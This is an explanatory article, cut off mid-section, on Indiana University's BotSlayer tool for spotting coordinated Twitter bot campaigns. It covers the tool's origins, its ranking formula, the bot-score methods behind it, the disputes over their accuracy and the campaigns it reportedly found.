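# BotSlayer: Indiana University's tool for spotting coordinated Twitter campaigns in real time

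## What BotSlayer was and where it came from

BotSlayer was free software for spotting coordinated campaigns on Twitter (now X) as they happened. A user entered search terms, such as the names of election candidates, and the program collected matching tweets as they appeared. It extracted the hashtags, links, phrases, account names, images and videos from those tweets and ranked them, putting the ones that automated accounts seemed to be pushing at the top. The Observatory on Social Media at Indiana University, a research group that studies how information and misinformation spread online, launched the tool in September 2019. The observatory's *Archived Projects* page now labels BotSlayer "Currently Unavailable". The observatory is still active, and in *New OSoMe tools* (2026) it announced updates to its other public tools in October 2026.

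### Bots, astroturfing and coordinated campaigns

Suppose a town council is about to vote on closing the high street to cars. A shopkeeper who opposes the plan opens fifty Twitter accounts under made-up names and writes a short program that posts the same angry hashtag from each account every few minutes and has the accounts retweet one another. A councillor who checks Twitter that evening sees what looks like widespread opposition in the town.

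Each of the fifty accounts is a social bot, meaning an account that software controls at least in part. Their constant posting and sharing is amplification, which makes a message look more popular than it is. Presenting one shopkeeper's opinion as if many people held it is astroturfing, a pun on fake grass roots. The fifty accounts form a coordinated campaign because they act together to push a message while appearing independent. If the shopkeeper instead paid fifty students to type the tweets by hand, the campaign would be just as coordinated without any bots, which is a problem for any tool that starts by looking for bots.

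Suppose a local reporter gets suspicious. Scrolling through a few hundred tweets won't settle the matter, so the reporter writes a program to request every tweet with the hashtag through Twitter's API (application programming interface), which lets outside software request data from the platform. Twitter decides who may use the API and how much data they may take. BotSlayer collected its tweets through the API, and each user first had to get access from Twitter.

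Real campaigns can be as small as the shopkeeper's campaign. *Detecting and Tracking Political Abuse in Social Media* (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2011) describes one from a special election in Massachusetts, in which nine fake accounts posted 929 tweets in 138 minutes. Every tweet linked to a website smearing one of the candidates, and many were addressed to people who had already shown an interest in the election. Within hours, a good share of those people had passed the link on, and Google was showing the site at the top of its results for the candidate's name.

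By that point most of the people spreading the link were real and sincere, so checking whether each of them was a bot would not have addressed the problem. The accounts that start a campaign can also look ordinary individually. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) explain in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* that a group of bots often becomes conspicuous only when someone looks at many of them together and sees them posting the same things. Many bots are also harmless. One account described in the paper just tweets the hour in imitation of Big Ben. Researchers have no agreed working definition of a social bot, because many accounts mix human and automated activity in ways that even specialists can't easily sort out.

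### The problem its makers named

*BotSlayer* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2019), the software paper that introduced the tool, describes two obstacles to catching this sort of manipulation. Collecting and analysing tweets takes a lot of storage and computing power, and finding suspicious patterns in them takes advanced programming skills. The paper adds that most studies of manipulation come out months or even years after the events.

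The makers gave another reason in an article for The Conversation. They thought that journalists, political campaigns, small businesses and the general public might know better than a university laboratory which discussions were likely to attract manipulators. The laboratory was already getting many requests for help collecting and analysing social media data. With their own tool, people could do this work without going through the laboratory. Ben Serrette, the lead software engineer, said in the Indiana Daily Student's *IU Observatory on Social Media develops tools to combat misinformation online* (2020) that the team wanted installation to be easy enough for "reporters and people without technical backgrounds".

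According to Indiana University's launch release, *BotSlayer* (2019), the team built the tool partly in response to political and news organisations, including The Associated Press, The New York Times and CNN, that wanted the observatory's existing tools to be faster, more powerful and easier to use.

### The earlier tools, from Truthy to an election tracker

BotSlayer reused a good deal of older work. Filippo Menczer, the computer scientist who directs the observatory, co-wrote the papers behind all four tools that led to it.

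The first was Truthy, a website that the group opened shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2010. It followed political hashtags, links and phrases through a sample of tweets and mapped who had retweeted or mentioned whom for each one. Machine learning then separated likely astroturf from ordinary talk, helped by visitors, who could press a button to label an item "truthy". Ratkiewicz and colleagues report that the system processed about 305 million tweets in six weeks and kept roughly 600,000 that were both political and popular enough to analyse. The group's research centre, CNetS, lists some of the finds in *Truthy tool identifies smear tactics on Twitter*, including networks of bot accounts that individuals used to promote fake news.

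Truthy judged messages by how they spread, while Botometer, which opened in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot, judged accounts. A user entered an account name, and the service fetched that account's recent tweets and tweets that mentioned it. From these it computed more than 1,000 features, which *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) groups into six classes, including the timing of posts, the language and the account's contacts. The result was a bot score, which was higher the more automated the account looked. By early 2019 Botometer was handling over a quarter of a million requests a day, according to Yang and colleagues. Because users had to supply the account to check, it could not help them find a campaign that nobody had noticed yet.

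In May 2016 the group launched the observatory as a public hub for such tools, as MeriTalk noted in an interview with Menczer. Davis, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016) describe it in *OSoMe* as the product of six years of joint work coordinated by the university's Network Science Institute.

Hoaxy dates from the same year. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016) first described it in *Hoaxy* as a system that tracked tweets linking to 71 fake-news sites and six fact-checking sites. In their early data, the sharing of fact checks lagged that of misinformation by about 13 hours. By the time of BotSlayer, people could also use Hoaxy to search for a topic and see a map of which accounts had passed it to which others.

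The direct ancestor was Bot Electioneering Volume, or BEV, a public website that tracked likely bots in tweets about the 2018 midterms. Yang, Hui and Menczer (2019), in *Bot Electioneering Volume*, started from a few common political hashtags and added others that appeared alongside them. They removed six that were too general, which left 104, and then put in one for each state's Senate race. Botometer supplied the bot scores. Each day BEV compared two averages:

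BEV = (E − R) / R

E is the average bot score of the accounts that posted the election tweets, with prolific accounts counting for more, and R is the same average for a random sample of tweets. If E were 1.5 and R were 1.2, BEV would be 25%, meaning the accounts tweeting about the election looked 25% more bot-like than those on Twitter overall.

Because BEV was an average, it could fall even if bots stayed just as active. It fell sharply on 6 and 7 November, election day and the day after, and Yang and colleagues suspected that an influx of ordinary users had diluted the bot activity. More useful for later work, the site also listed the hashtags, accounts and links that likely bots were tweeting most, each with a link to Hoaxy. The site ran from 22 October to 30 December 2018 and drew over 3,000 visits.

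BotSlayer let users pick their own topics, while BEV showed only those the laboratory had picked. It ranked individual hashtags and links by a combined suspicion score called the BS level ("BS" for BotSlayer). The code repository, Observatory on Social Media's *BEV (Bot Electioneering Volume)*, describes BotSlayer as "BEV plus many new features". BotSlayer's code also reflects this origin, since the database, its user name and its default password are all "bev" in the open-source edition.

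### The 2018 voter-discouragement case

The publicity for BotSlayer's launch drew on an episode from the 2018 midterms that is easily mistaken for a BotSlayer success. In late September and early October, Twitter deleted many automated accounts that posed as Democrats and discouraged people from voting. Some told Democratic men to stay at home because their votes would drown out the voice of women. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which supports the party's candidates for the House of Representatives, had reported the accounts. The story came out on 2 November, when Reuters published *Twitter deletes over 10,000 accounts seeking to discourage voting* (Bing, 2018).

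VOA's *Twitter Deletes 10K Accounts That Sought to Discourage US Voting*, a longer version of the Reuters story, attributes the Democrats' figure of 10,000 to three people familiar with the party's effort. Twitter confirmed that it had acted but wouldn't confirm a number, according to BuzzFeed News' *Twitter Deleted Thousands Of Accounts That Were Posing As Democrats*. The company said it believed someone was running the network from inside the United States, according to Fox 47 News' *Twitter took down thousands of accounts that discouraged voting in midterms*.

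It is less clear how much credit the Indiana tools deserve. BotSlayer's makers wrote in The Conversation that Botometer "was able to identify" the accounts. Reuters gave the tools less credit, reporting that the committee had developed its own detection system, built in part from Botometer and Hoaxy (misspelled "Hoaxley" in the story). Neither article gives the number of bots Botometer identified or the number of innocent accounts the committee's system flagged. The case is therefore decent evidence that a campaign organisation could use the tools in practice, but very little evidence of their accuracy.

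The deletions happened nearly a year before BotSlayer's launch, and even BEV didn't start collecting tweets until 22 October, after the deletions had ended. However, in the Indiana University release, Simon Rosenberg, a Democratic strategist who advised the committee in that election, says "we used an earlier version of BotSlayer". According to the same release, the tools behind the report to Twitter were Botometer and Hoaxy. Rosenberg most likely meant those two, since BotSlayer combined technology from both, but he may have meant an unreleased prototype.

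### Releases, authors and funders

The university issued its press release on 12 September 2019, and the next day Menczer (2019), in *BotSlayer*, announced the tool to the observatory's mailing list. The software paper followed on 18 October in the *Journal of Open Source Software*. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *BotSlayer*, demonstrated the tool in a three-page paper published the next year in the proceedings of a conference on web and social media. On 17 September 2020 the team released version 1.3, which added alerts, among other changes. Menczer (2020), in *BotSlayer v1.3*, explained that the team had held back other planned features to release this version in time for people to monitor the presidential election.

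Pik-Mai Hui is the first author of both papers. Kai-Cheng Yang, Christopher Torres-Lugo and Menczer co-wrote both, and the software paper has four more authors: Zachary Monroe, from the same research centre, and Marc McCarty, Benjamin Serrette and Valentin Pentchev, from the Network Science Institute. It was a small team for software that strangers were meant to install and rely on. When version 1.3 came out, CNetS thanked three students (Hui, Torres-Lugo and Yang) and one developer, Serrette, in *BotSlayer tool to expose disinformation networks*.

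The launch release credits a gift from Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Craigslist founder's charity. The conference paper also acknowledges support from two American foundations, the Democracy Fund and the Knight Foundation, and from the Network Science Institute and DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. For version 1.3, Menczer thanked the same backers except DARPA, along with the university's computing school, media school and research office.

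### Two editions, and data in return

BotSlayer came in two free editions. The Community Edition, BotSlayer-CE, was open source. It scored accounts with a few simple rules, such as whether an account tweeted very often or still had the default profile picture, and users could replace these rules with their own bot detector. The full version, also called "Pro" in the software paper, was closed source because it used the observatory's proprietary bot detection software.

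According to the Observatory on Social Media's project documentation, *BotSlayer-CE*, the full version could also detect coordination between accounts and made searches easier to set up, while the team maintained the Community Edition less actively. A reporter without technical training would have wanted the full version, but an outside researcher could check how the tool calculated its scores only in the Community Edition.

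BotSlayer was free, but in exchange it sent anonymous usage data back to the laboratory for research, in a way that the makers said complied with Twitter's terms. Menczer called the tool a "crowdsourcing platform" for this reason. The arrangement fits the makers' belief that outsiders knew better where to look, since each newsroom or campaign that set up a search would point the laboratory towards a topic it might not have thought to watch. The laboratory hoped to use the data to study manipulation and detect it earlier. Neither the launch announcement nor the conference paper lists what the data contained.

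## How BotSlayer collected tweets and ranked suspicious content

BotSlayer ran on a computer that the user owned or rented. To get the full version, users had to fill in an online form, log in to a Google account to prove their identity and accept a licence. These steps come from *Botometer*, a page on an unrelated website that, despite its title, reproduces the observatory's installation guide for BotSlayer.

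The guide gave three ways to install BotSlayer. The easiest was to rent a server from Amazon. Another was to use an installer for Mac computers, but the Mac then had to stay on and connected to the internet constantly. People with some technical skill could also install BotSlayer on their own server with Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run.

BotSlayer was free, but users often had to pay for a server to run it. According to the guide, Amazon's free server might handle a narrow topic such as #vaccines but would probably crash on election tweets or breaking news. For busy topics, the observatory recommended a server that cost at least $0.20 an hour, or $144 for 30 days. The guide also warned that the program did not send its password securely over the network. Someone who intercepted the password could change the search, lock the user out or steal the user's Twitter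 keys, which is a concern for newsrooms investigating social media manipulation.

### From search terms to a ranked table

Once the program was running, the reporter would have opened its configuration page in a web browser, pasted in the access keys that Twitter issued to developers, and typed search terms separated by commas. BotSlayer kept searching for the same terms until the user changed them. Queries could be fairly broad. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues used BotSlayer to study the Hong Kong protests in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), collecting tweets with any of a couple of dozen hashtags in six languages.

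BotSlayer passed the terms to Twitter's filtering API, which sent back matching public tweets as people posted them. The program then pulled the entities out of each tweet. Suppose one of the shopkeeper's accounts tweets "Save our shops! #OpenHighStreet @TownCouncil" with a photo and a link to a petition. Its entities are the hashtag, the council's account name, the photo, the link, and perhaps the phrase "save our shops".

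The program stored all this in a database with three main tables. One held the complete tweets, another held the entities, and the third recorded which entities appeared in which tweets. The third table let the program find every tweet that contained #OpenHighStreet and count the accounts that posted them. Users who knew how to query a database could also read the raw tweets.

Most users would have looked only at the dashboard, a web page with a table of the 1,000 most suspicious entities. The table refreshed automatically, with the highest BS level at the top. According to the software paper by Hui and colleagues, users could also sort the table by other measures, filter it by keyword or type of entity, and export the figures as a spreadsheet.

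### Gaps in the data

BotSlayer's makers wrote in The Conversation that it collected "all matching tweets – not just a sample", unlike many of the laboratory's older tools, which searched a 10% random sample of Twitter traffic. However, collection would "momentarily halt" if a query matched more than 1% of all Twitter traffic at any time, according to osome-iu's *BotSlayer-CE (Community Edition)*, the instructions that the observatory published with the open-source code.

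Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, put Twitter's traffic at about 500 million public tweets a day, so the 1% limit was about 5 million a day, or 58 a second. Tweets about a local dispute over a high street would never come close to that. Tweets matching a list of popular election hashtags might pass the limit during a televised debate, even if the day's total was well below 5 million.

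The gaps would therefore have come when a topic was busiest, which is when a campaign might be trying hardest to get attention. They could also have distorted the ranking. If collection stopped during a surge, BotSlayer would have undercounted tweets in that period and then overestimated growth in the next one.

The other limit was that a new installation needed at least eight hours of data for meaningful analysis, according to osome-iu's instructions, even though entities appeared on the dashboard within minutes. This was probably because the ranking compared each four-hour period with the one before it. A reporter who installed BotSlayer after noticing a suspicious hashtag could easily have missed the campaign's first burst, so the tool worked best for people who had picked the right topic in advance.

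### The four features and the BS level

BotSlayer calculated four features for each entity over a four-hour window that moved forward with time:

- Volume is the number of tweets containing the entity.
- Trendiness is the volume divided by the volume in the previous window. A value of 1 means no change, and 8 means eight times as many tweets.
- Diversity is the number of different accounts divided by the number of tweets they posted. It equals 1 if every tweet comes from a different account, and it approaches 0 if a few accounts post nearly everything.
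- Botness measures how bot-like the accounts are. The corresponding column on the dashboard showed their average bot score, according to Hui and colleagues in the conference paper.

Trendiness favoured sudden campaigns. A link that accounts pushed at the same rate for weeks would have had a trendiness of about 1. For a brand-new hashtag, trendiness is undefined because the calculation divides by the previous volume, which is zero. Neither paper explains how BotSlayer handled this, although a new campaign may well use a new hashtag.

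To combine the four features, the makers used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns several measurements into a score between 0 and 1. Its general form is:

z = b₀ + b₁ × volume + b₂ × trendiness + b₃ × diversity + b₄ × botness

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts z, which can be any number, to a value between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the entities. The coefficients b set how much each feature counts. If b₂ is positive, faster growth makes an entity look more suspicious. The makers fitted the coefficients to reproduce, as closely as possible, the labels that people had assigned by hand to a training set of examples.

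Neither paper gives the coefficients, the number of labelled examples, the topics they came from or the test for calling one suspicious, so a reader can't recalculate a BS level from the papers. Because BotSlayer's ranking depended on labelled examples, it may have worked less well on campaigns that looked very different from them. The conference paper calls the method "anomaly detection", though that term often refers to finding unusual cases without labelled examples.

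### Why middling diversity was a warning sign

According to the software paper, entities tended to be more suspicious if they had high volume, trendiness and botness but intermediate diversity. The paper doesn't explain why diversity would be intermediate, but a few examples suggest a reason. If 400 people each tweet a hashtag once, diversity is 1, as it might be in an ordinary conversation. If one account tweets it 400 times, diversity is 0.0025, but that is spam rather than coordination. A group of accounts that each tweet it several times falls in between.

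Real campaigns don't always fit this pattern. The nine fake accounts in the Massachusetts smear campaign averaged about 100 tweets each, which gives a diversity of about 0.01, much closer to the lone spammer's than to the middle of the scale. Diversity would have risen as real people shared the link, so this feature might have helped detect the campaign only after it had started to work. High volume and botness could have revealed it sooner.

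Another problem is that no value of b₃ makes the term b₃ × diversity in the formula above largest at intermediate diversity. The term can only rise or fall steadily as diversity increases, so a positive b₃ adds the most suspicion to the ordinary conversation and a negative b₃ adds the most to the lone spammer.

The usual solution is to transform the feature first. For example, the makers could have replaced diversity, d, with d × (1 − d). This is about 0.002 for the lone spammer, 0.21 for a diversity of 0.30 and 0 for the ordinary conversation. The papers don't mention any transformation, so either the makers used one without describing it or the formula only roughly matched their intuition.

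### An invented example

Suppose the reporter's table contains two hashtags with the same number of tweets in the last four hours. All the figures are invented.

| | Hashtag A | Hashtag B |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets in the previous window | 50 | 360 |
| Tweets in this window (volume) | 400 | 400 |
| Accounts posting in this window | 120 | 380 |
| Trendiness | 400 / 50 = 8 | 400 / 360 ≈ 1.1 |
| Diversity | 120 / 400 = 0.30 | 380 / 400 = 0.95 |
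| Botness | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Someone who looked only at the number of tweets would see no difference between them. To compare their ranks, subtract B's z from A's. The volumes cancel out, which leaves:

z(A) − z(B) ≈ 6.9 × b₂ + 0.6 × b₄ + the difference due to diversity

The makers intuitively consider high trendiness and botness suspicious, which implies that b₂ and b₄ are positive. Their intuition also implies that a diversity of 0.30 should add more suspicion than 0.95. All three parts are then positive, so A ranks above B whatever the coefficients are. The size of the gap and each hashtag's BS level depend on the missing coefficients.

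Now suppose the shopkeeper pays fifty students to type 400 tweets by hand, again up from 50. Trendiness is still 8, but botness might be only 0.2, the same as for B. Diversity is 0.125, which may or may not count as intermediate. The students' hashtag could still outrank B because it grew so quickly, but botness, the feature meant to pick out bots, would give it no advantage.

### Where the bot scores came from

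The accuracy of botness depended on the underlying bot scores, which the two editions calculated differently. The Community Edition used four rules to check whether an account tweeted frequently, had a default profile picture, quickly added "friends" (Twitter's term for the accounts it follows), and had many more friends than followers. Accounts with these traits got scores close to 1. The software paper doesn't give the rules' cut-offs or weights.

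Three of the four rules could count against a real person who joined Twitter last week to follow the council debate, followed 300 neighbours and local businesses, and hadn't uploaded a photo yet. The makers acknowledged that the rules would suit some bots and not others. The installation guide warned that the rules might not be suitable for research and strongly recommended the full version.

The full version used BotometerLite, a faster relative of Botometer, according to the same guide. The conference paper supports this by citing the work behind BotometerLite as the source of its bot scores. Botometer would have been far too slow for a live stream because it had to request each account's recent tweets and mentions. Twitter's limits allowed it to check only 43,200 accounts a day with one key, according to Yang and colleagues, while a busy BotSlayer query could bring in millions of tweets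 a day.

BotometerLite avoided the problem by using information that BotSlayer already had. Every tweet from the API came with its author's profile, including the account's name, creation date, and follower, friend and tweet counts. Yang and colleagues turned this into 20 features. Some were rates, such as tweets per hour since the account opened. Another measured how likely the sequence of characters in the account name was, because some bots have random strings for names.

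A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, then calculated the bot score. Each tree sorts accounts by a series of simple tests on the features. In the model that Yang and colleagues chose, a long account name and many friends raised the score, while being verified lowered it. Their program could score almost 900 million tweets a day on one desktop computer, more than the total posted on Twitter each day at the time.

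Using the profile in the tweet also helped because, as *Social Bots* (2023) points out, it showed the account as it was when BotSlayer collected the tweet. If the shopkeeper later gave all fifty accounts sensible names, the old tweets would still carry the old names.

To achieve this speed, BotometerLite ignored what an account tweeted and whom it interacted with. It also scored each account separately and so, Yang and colleagues note, could not detect coordination. In BotSlayer, signs of coordination could come only from looking at the accounts that posted the same entity.

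### What the user did next

The reporter could start with the entities that had high BS levels. The next step was usually to find out who was spreading an entity, and each row of the table had two buttons that opened a map in Hoaxy. One mapped the tweets that BotSlayer had collected, and the other ran a new search on Twitter. On the map, each dot was an account, coloured by its bot score, and each line was a retweet, quote or mention that passed the entity from one account to another. Users could replay the spread from the beginning and read the tweets involved. For the shopkeeper's hashtag, a replay might show the fifty accounts retweeting one another before any real residents joined in.

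Other buttons drew a timeline or searched for the entity on Google, Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and 4chan. For a photo or video, the Google button searched for copies of the picture, which could reveal that a photo of a "closed shop" in the town came from somewhere else. "Time Warp" showed the dashboard as it had looked at earlier times, so the reporter could check in the morning what had been at the top overnight. How far back the data went depended on storage, and the installation guide recommended at least 100 GB to keep data for more than several days.

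Version 1.3 let users write their own alert rules, so they no longer had to keep watching the dashboard. When an entity met the conditions, BotSlayer sent them a direct message on Twitter. According to Menczer, it also extracted phrases better in languages other than English. Users could collect a random 1% of tweets instead of choosing search terms, which let them look for campaigns without guessing the topic but captured far fewer tweets from each one.

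Another addition was a pop-up showing the distribution of bot scores among the accounts posting an entity. An average score of 0.5 could mean that every account looked slightly odd, or that half were obvious bots and half obvious humans. The second case is much more interesting to someone looking for a campaign.

Version 1.3 also reported coordination for each entity and displayed it in Hoaxy. Menczer didn't explain in his announcement how BotSlayer calculated coordination. The laboratory was working on a general method for detecting it at about the same time, and Pacheco and colleagues planned to build that method into BotSlayer. The method starts with a behaviour that independent people would rarely share, such as posting the same five or more hashtags in the same order on the same day. The program connects accounts that share the behaviour, drops weak connections if necessary, and searches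 for groups among the remaining accounts.

This method doesn't depend on bot scores, so it could in principle catch the fifty paid students. Pacheco and colleagues checked the bot scores of the coordinated accounts in three of their datasets, and in two, most of the accounts looked human. Coordination doesn't prove deception, since activists often agree on a hashtag to draw attention to their cause. The researchers therefore recommended inspecting each group by hand before deciding what it was.

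## What tests and reported finds show about its accuracy

Researchers have often tested the kind of bot scores that BotSlayer relied on, but the tool's makers published no test of its ranking. The remaining evidence is a handful of campaigns that the makers and users say the tool found.

### The Community Edition's rules

The only accuracy figure in either BotSlayer paper is for the four rules that scored accounts in the Community Edition. Hui and colleagues report an AUC (area under the curve) of about 0.70 on accounts already labeled as bot or human. This means the rules scored a randomly chosen bot above a randomly chosen human about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect detector.

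A detector's AUC doesn't depend on how common bots are, but the value of its warnings does. Suppose 1,000 accounts are tweeting about the high street and 100 of them are bots. The reporter picks a cut-off score that catches 65% of the bots but also flags 35% of the humans, which is about what a detector with an AUC of 0.70 can do. This flags 65 bots and 315 humans, so if the reporter published the list of flagged accounts, only 17% of them would be bots.

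BotSlayer could work with less accurate bot scores because it averaged them over all the accounts posting an entity. With the same cut-off, the reporter would expect to flag 38% of the accounts behind a hashtag with 10% bots, and 53% of those behind a hashtag with 60% bots. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap if each hashtag had 400 accounts, but it often would if each had ten. Even a weak detector could therefore help to pick out a large campaign.

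Averaging can't remove errors that are all in the same direction, though. If a debate attracts hundreds of new Twitter users, whom the rules tend to mistake for bots, the average will be too high.

### BotometerLite on unfamiliar accounts

The full version used BotometerLite, which was tested much more thoroughly. Yang and colleagues wanted a detector that would work on accounts unlike those in its training data. They gathered 14 sets of labelled accounts, containing about 94,000 bots and 43,000 humans. Eight of these sets had already been used to train Botometer, and the researchers trained a separate model on each of the 247 combinations of those eight that included both bots and humans.

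The researchers then ranked the models on six tests. One was cross-validation, which splits the training accounts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. Four used accounts from datasets that none of the models had been trained on. The last measured how closely each model's results matched Botometer's on 100,000 random accounts. They multiplied each model's six ranks and chose the model with the lowest product.

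The winner had learned from only five of the eight sets. A model that learned from all eight had a lower AUC in every test, probably because some of the sets contradicted one another about what a bot looks like. The winner's AUC figures, next to Botometer's, were:

| Accounts in the test | BotometerLite | Botometer |
|---|---|---|
| Training accounts (cross-validation) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Self-declared bots and verified humans | 0.99 | 0.92 |
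| Accounts tweeting about the 2018 midterms | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Accounts from Twitter's live stream, labelled by four students | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Accounts retweeting in Italian, labelled by hand | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The last two results are no better than the 0.70 of the Community Edition's simple rules, though the comparison is rough because the rules were tested on different accounts. Yang and colleagues considered the performance acceptable, noting that these two datasets were hard even for models trained only on them, which reached 0.84 and 0.87.

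The best cut-off also changed with the data, from 0.48 in cross-validation to 0.32 on the unseen sets. At 0.32, the tool caught 68% of the bots in the unseen sets, and 88% of the accounts it flagged were bots. However, those sets combined had about four bots for every human. Bots are a minority on Twitter, so a larger share of the accounts flagged there at the same cut-off would be human.

### Problems with the labelled data

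The midterm result looks the most relevant to BotSlayer, since elections were one of its main uses, but the test may have been easy. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that a single yes-or-no question could sort the same accounts with 97% accuracy.

Hays and colleagues tested whether very simple models could match the best published detectors. They used decision trees with at most four questions in a row, and on most of the 11 benchmark datasets these came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy. Some of that accuracy came from quirks in the data. In one popular dataset, checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" gave 98% accuracy because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters. BotometerLite was trained on a version of this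 dataset. It couldn't have learned to check for "earthquake" because it didn't take tweets as input, but Hays and colleagues found a second question that worked about as well.

Tests on unfamiliar datasets suggest that bots are not so easy to recognise. Hays and colleagues trained models on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. In six of ten cases, the balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of bots and humans labelled correctly) was between 0.52 and 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Most of the better results were on datasets that shared accounts with the training data or came from the same research group.

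Hays and colleagues didn't test BotometerLite, but their models in this experiment used only counts of followers, friends, tweets and lists. BotometerLite used these counts and other profile information. BotometerLite's uneven results on unseen accounts fit the same pattern, so a newsroom had little reason to expect an AUC of 0.99 on a new topic.

The problem has outlasted BotSlayer. In a later review, *Social Bots*, Botometer's makers acknowledge that accuracy declines on accounts that differ greatly from the training data. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) still describes this as a challenge, and adds that large language models have made bots better at imitating people.

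### The dispute over false positives

Other critics tested Botometer on accounts whose owners they could identify. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected daily scores from version 3 for 4,134 accounts over three months. The accounts included American and German politicians, openly automated bots, and a labelled set from Botometer's makers. The overall AUC was 0.85. It was 0.93 for American politicians against mostly English-language bots, but 0.76 for German politicians against German bots.

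Next they adjusted the mix so that 15% of the accounts were bots, matching an earlier estimate for Twitter as a whole, and applied a strict cut-off of 0.76 from a published study. Of the accounts above the cut-off, 41% were human, and about 80% of the bots fell below it. Scores also changed over time, with 27% of the newly collected bots scoring both above and below the cut-off during the three months.

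Botometer's makers suggested that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians above the cut-off and found only one likely case of automation, a politician whose Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted.

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil repeated an earlier study that had used the 0.76 cut-off to estimate that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. In May 2019, they got 51.8%. They sorted the 270,572 flagged accounts by score and examined every 2,500th one by hand, 109 in total. Across this sample and others, they inspected hundreds of flagged accounts and found no social bots, which they defined as automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion.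 Most of the accounts belonged to ordinary people and showed no trace of automation.

In *Botometer 101*, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) defended Botometer, accusing critics of cherry-picking and reporting a cross-validation AUC of 0.99 for version 4. They also advised researchers to check any cut-off against their own data. The accusation applies better to tests on hand-picked groups, such as the Nobel laureates whom Gallwitz and Kreil also tried, than to a sample of every 2,500th flagged account. The 0.99 is also limited evidence of accuracy, since the BotometerLite paper itself warns that good cross-validation results don't guarantee good results on unseen accounts.

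Both sides were arguing about Botometer, so their findings only partly apply to BotSlayer. BotometerLite gave up some accuracy for speed, and its scores often differed from Botometer's. Across the 100,000 random accounts, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.60, where 1 would mean that both tools ranked the accounts in the same order. An account that Botometer wrongly flagged might therefore have had a low score in BotSlayer, or the other way round.

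BotSlayer's ranking avoided one of the critics' main complaints because it compared entities by their average scores, without a cut-off. Gallwitz and Kreil argue that using a cut-off to estimate the share of bots is circular, because a researcher can get almost any answer by moving it.

However, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also considered replacing cut-offs with the overall distribution of scores, and advised against it. Groups with the same share of bots had different distributions, and so did groups made up entirely of humans. This is a problem for botness because a hashtag popular with one kind of person could have had a higher average score than a hashtag popular with another kind, even if no bots posted either.

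Rauchfleisch and Kaiser still recommended using Botometer, as one step in an investigation in which people examine individual accounts. BotSlayer's makers expected people to use the dashboard in a similar way.

### No published test of the ranking

Accurate bot scores would not have guaranteed an accurate ranking, because botness was only one of the four features used to calculate the BS level, and its weight is unknown. Neither BotSlayer paper reports how often a high BS level pointed to a real campaign or how many real campaigns got a low one.

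BotSlayer's makers had labelled entities by hand to fit the formula. As a basic test, they could have set some of these aside and reported how well the BS level separated the suspicious ones from the rest. A better test would have run BotSlayer on several topics, asked people who couldn't see the ranking to judge the entities, and counted the real campaigns among the top 20. Without such a count, users couldn't know whether to expect one campaign there or fifteen. The dashboard listed the 1,000 most suspicious entities, so it would have ranked some entities at the top even for a topic with no campaign.

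Searches of the web and research databases turn up no independent evaluation of BotSlayer's BS level. Papers that mention the tool tend to do so in passing. For example, *What Types of COVID-19 Conspiracies are Populated by Twitter Bots?* (2020) lists it among the available tools but uses Botometer for its own analysis.

### Campaigns that BotSlayer reportedly found

The best-documented find came two months before the launch. On 10 July 2019, one of the laboratory's own BotSlayer systems, which tracked US politics, flagged a large group of tweets. According to the makers' article in The Conversation, most came from brand-new accounts whose names ended in a string of numbers, such as @MariaTu34743110. The accounts posted and retweeted links to a single YouTube video attacking Bill Browder, a financier at the centre of a dispute between the United States and Russia. The team then identified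 more than 80 likely bots working together to draw attention to Browder's alleged wrongdoing. The conference paper by Hui and colleagues describes them as a Russian botnet and the video as a false news report.

This is decent evidence that BotSlayer could bring a campaign to someone's attention while it was happening. The individual clues are weak, and Gallwitz and Kreil call digits in an account name a questionable sign of a bot. But dozens of new accounts with similar names promoting the same video are hard to explain as a coincidence. Neither publication explains how the team traced the accounts to Russia or mentions whether Twitter removed them. This was also a fairly easy case, since the accounts looked automated and concentrated on one link. A campaign with older accounts and several links would have been a harder test.

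The conference paper also includes an unnamed user's report that BotSlayer identified a large number of coordinated accounts spreading ISIS propaganda right after the death of the group's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in October 2019. Twitter suspended most of them almost immediately. The suspensions suggest that the accounts were spreading propaganda, but Twitter had reason to remove ISIS supporters whether or not they were bots or working together.

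Another user kept a list of likely bots that posted large volumes of partisan content. The makers wrote in The Conversation that news, political and civic organisations had tested BotSlayer and found many accounts posting "hyperpolitical content at a superhuman pace". These finds are weaker evidence of accuracy because both editions used an account's tweeting rate to calculate its bot score, so they would tend to flag frequent tweeters, some of whom may just be people who are very keen on politics.

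The same article describes cryptocurrency scams in which one account impersonated a celebrity such as Elon Musk and others retweeted its offer to make it look legitimate. It doesn't say that BotSlayer found any of these scams.

These few stories all come from BotSlayer's makers or from users whose reports the makers passed on. They leave out any campaigns that BotSlayer ranked too low for anyone to notice and the time users spent investigating hashtags that turned out to be harmless, so nobody can work out an error rate from them.

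### Paid teenagers and other campaigns without bots

In September 2020, The Washington Post reported that a pro-Trump youth group was paying teenagers in Phoenix to post political messages, and that 35 accounts had posted 4,401 tweets with identical content, about 126 per account.

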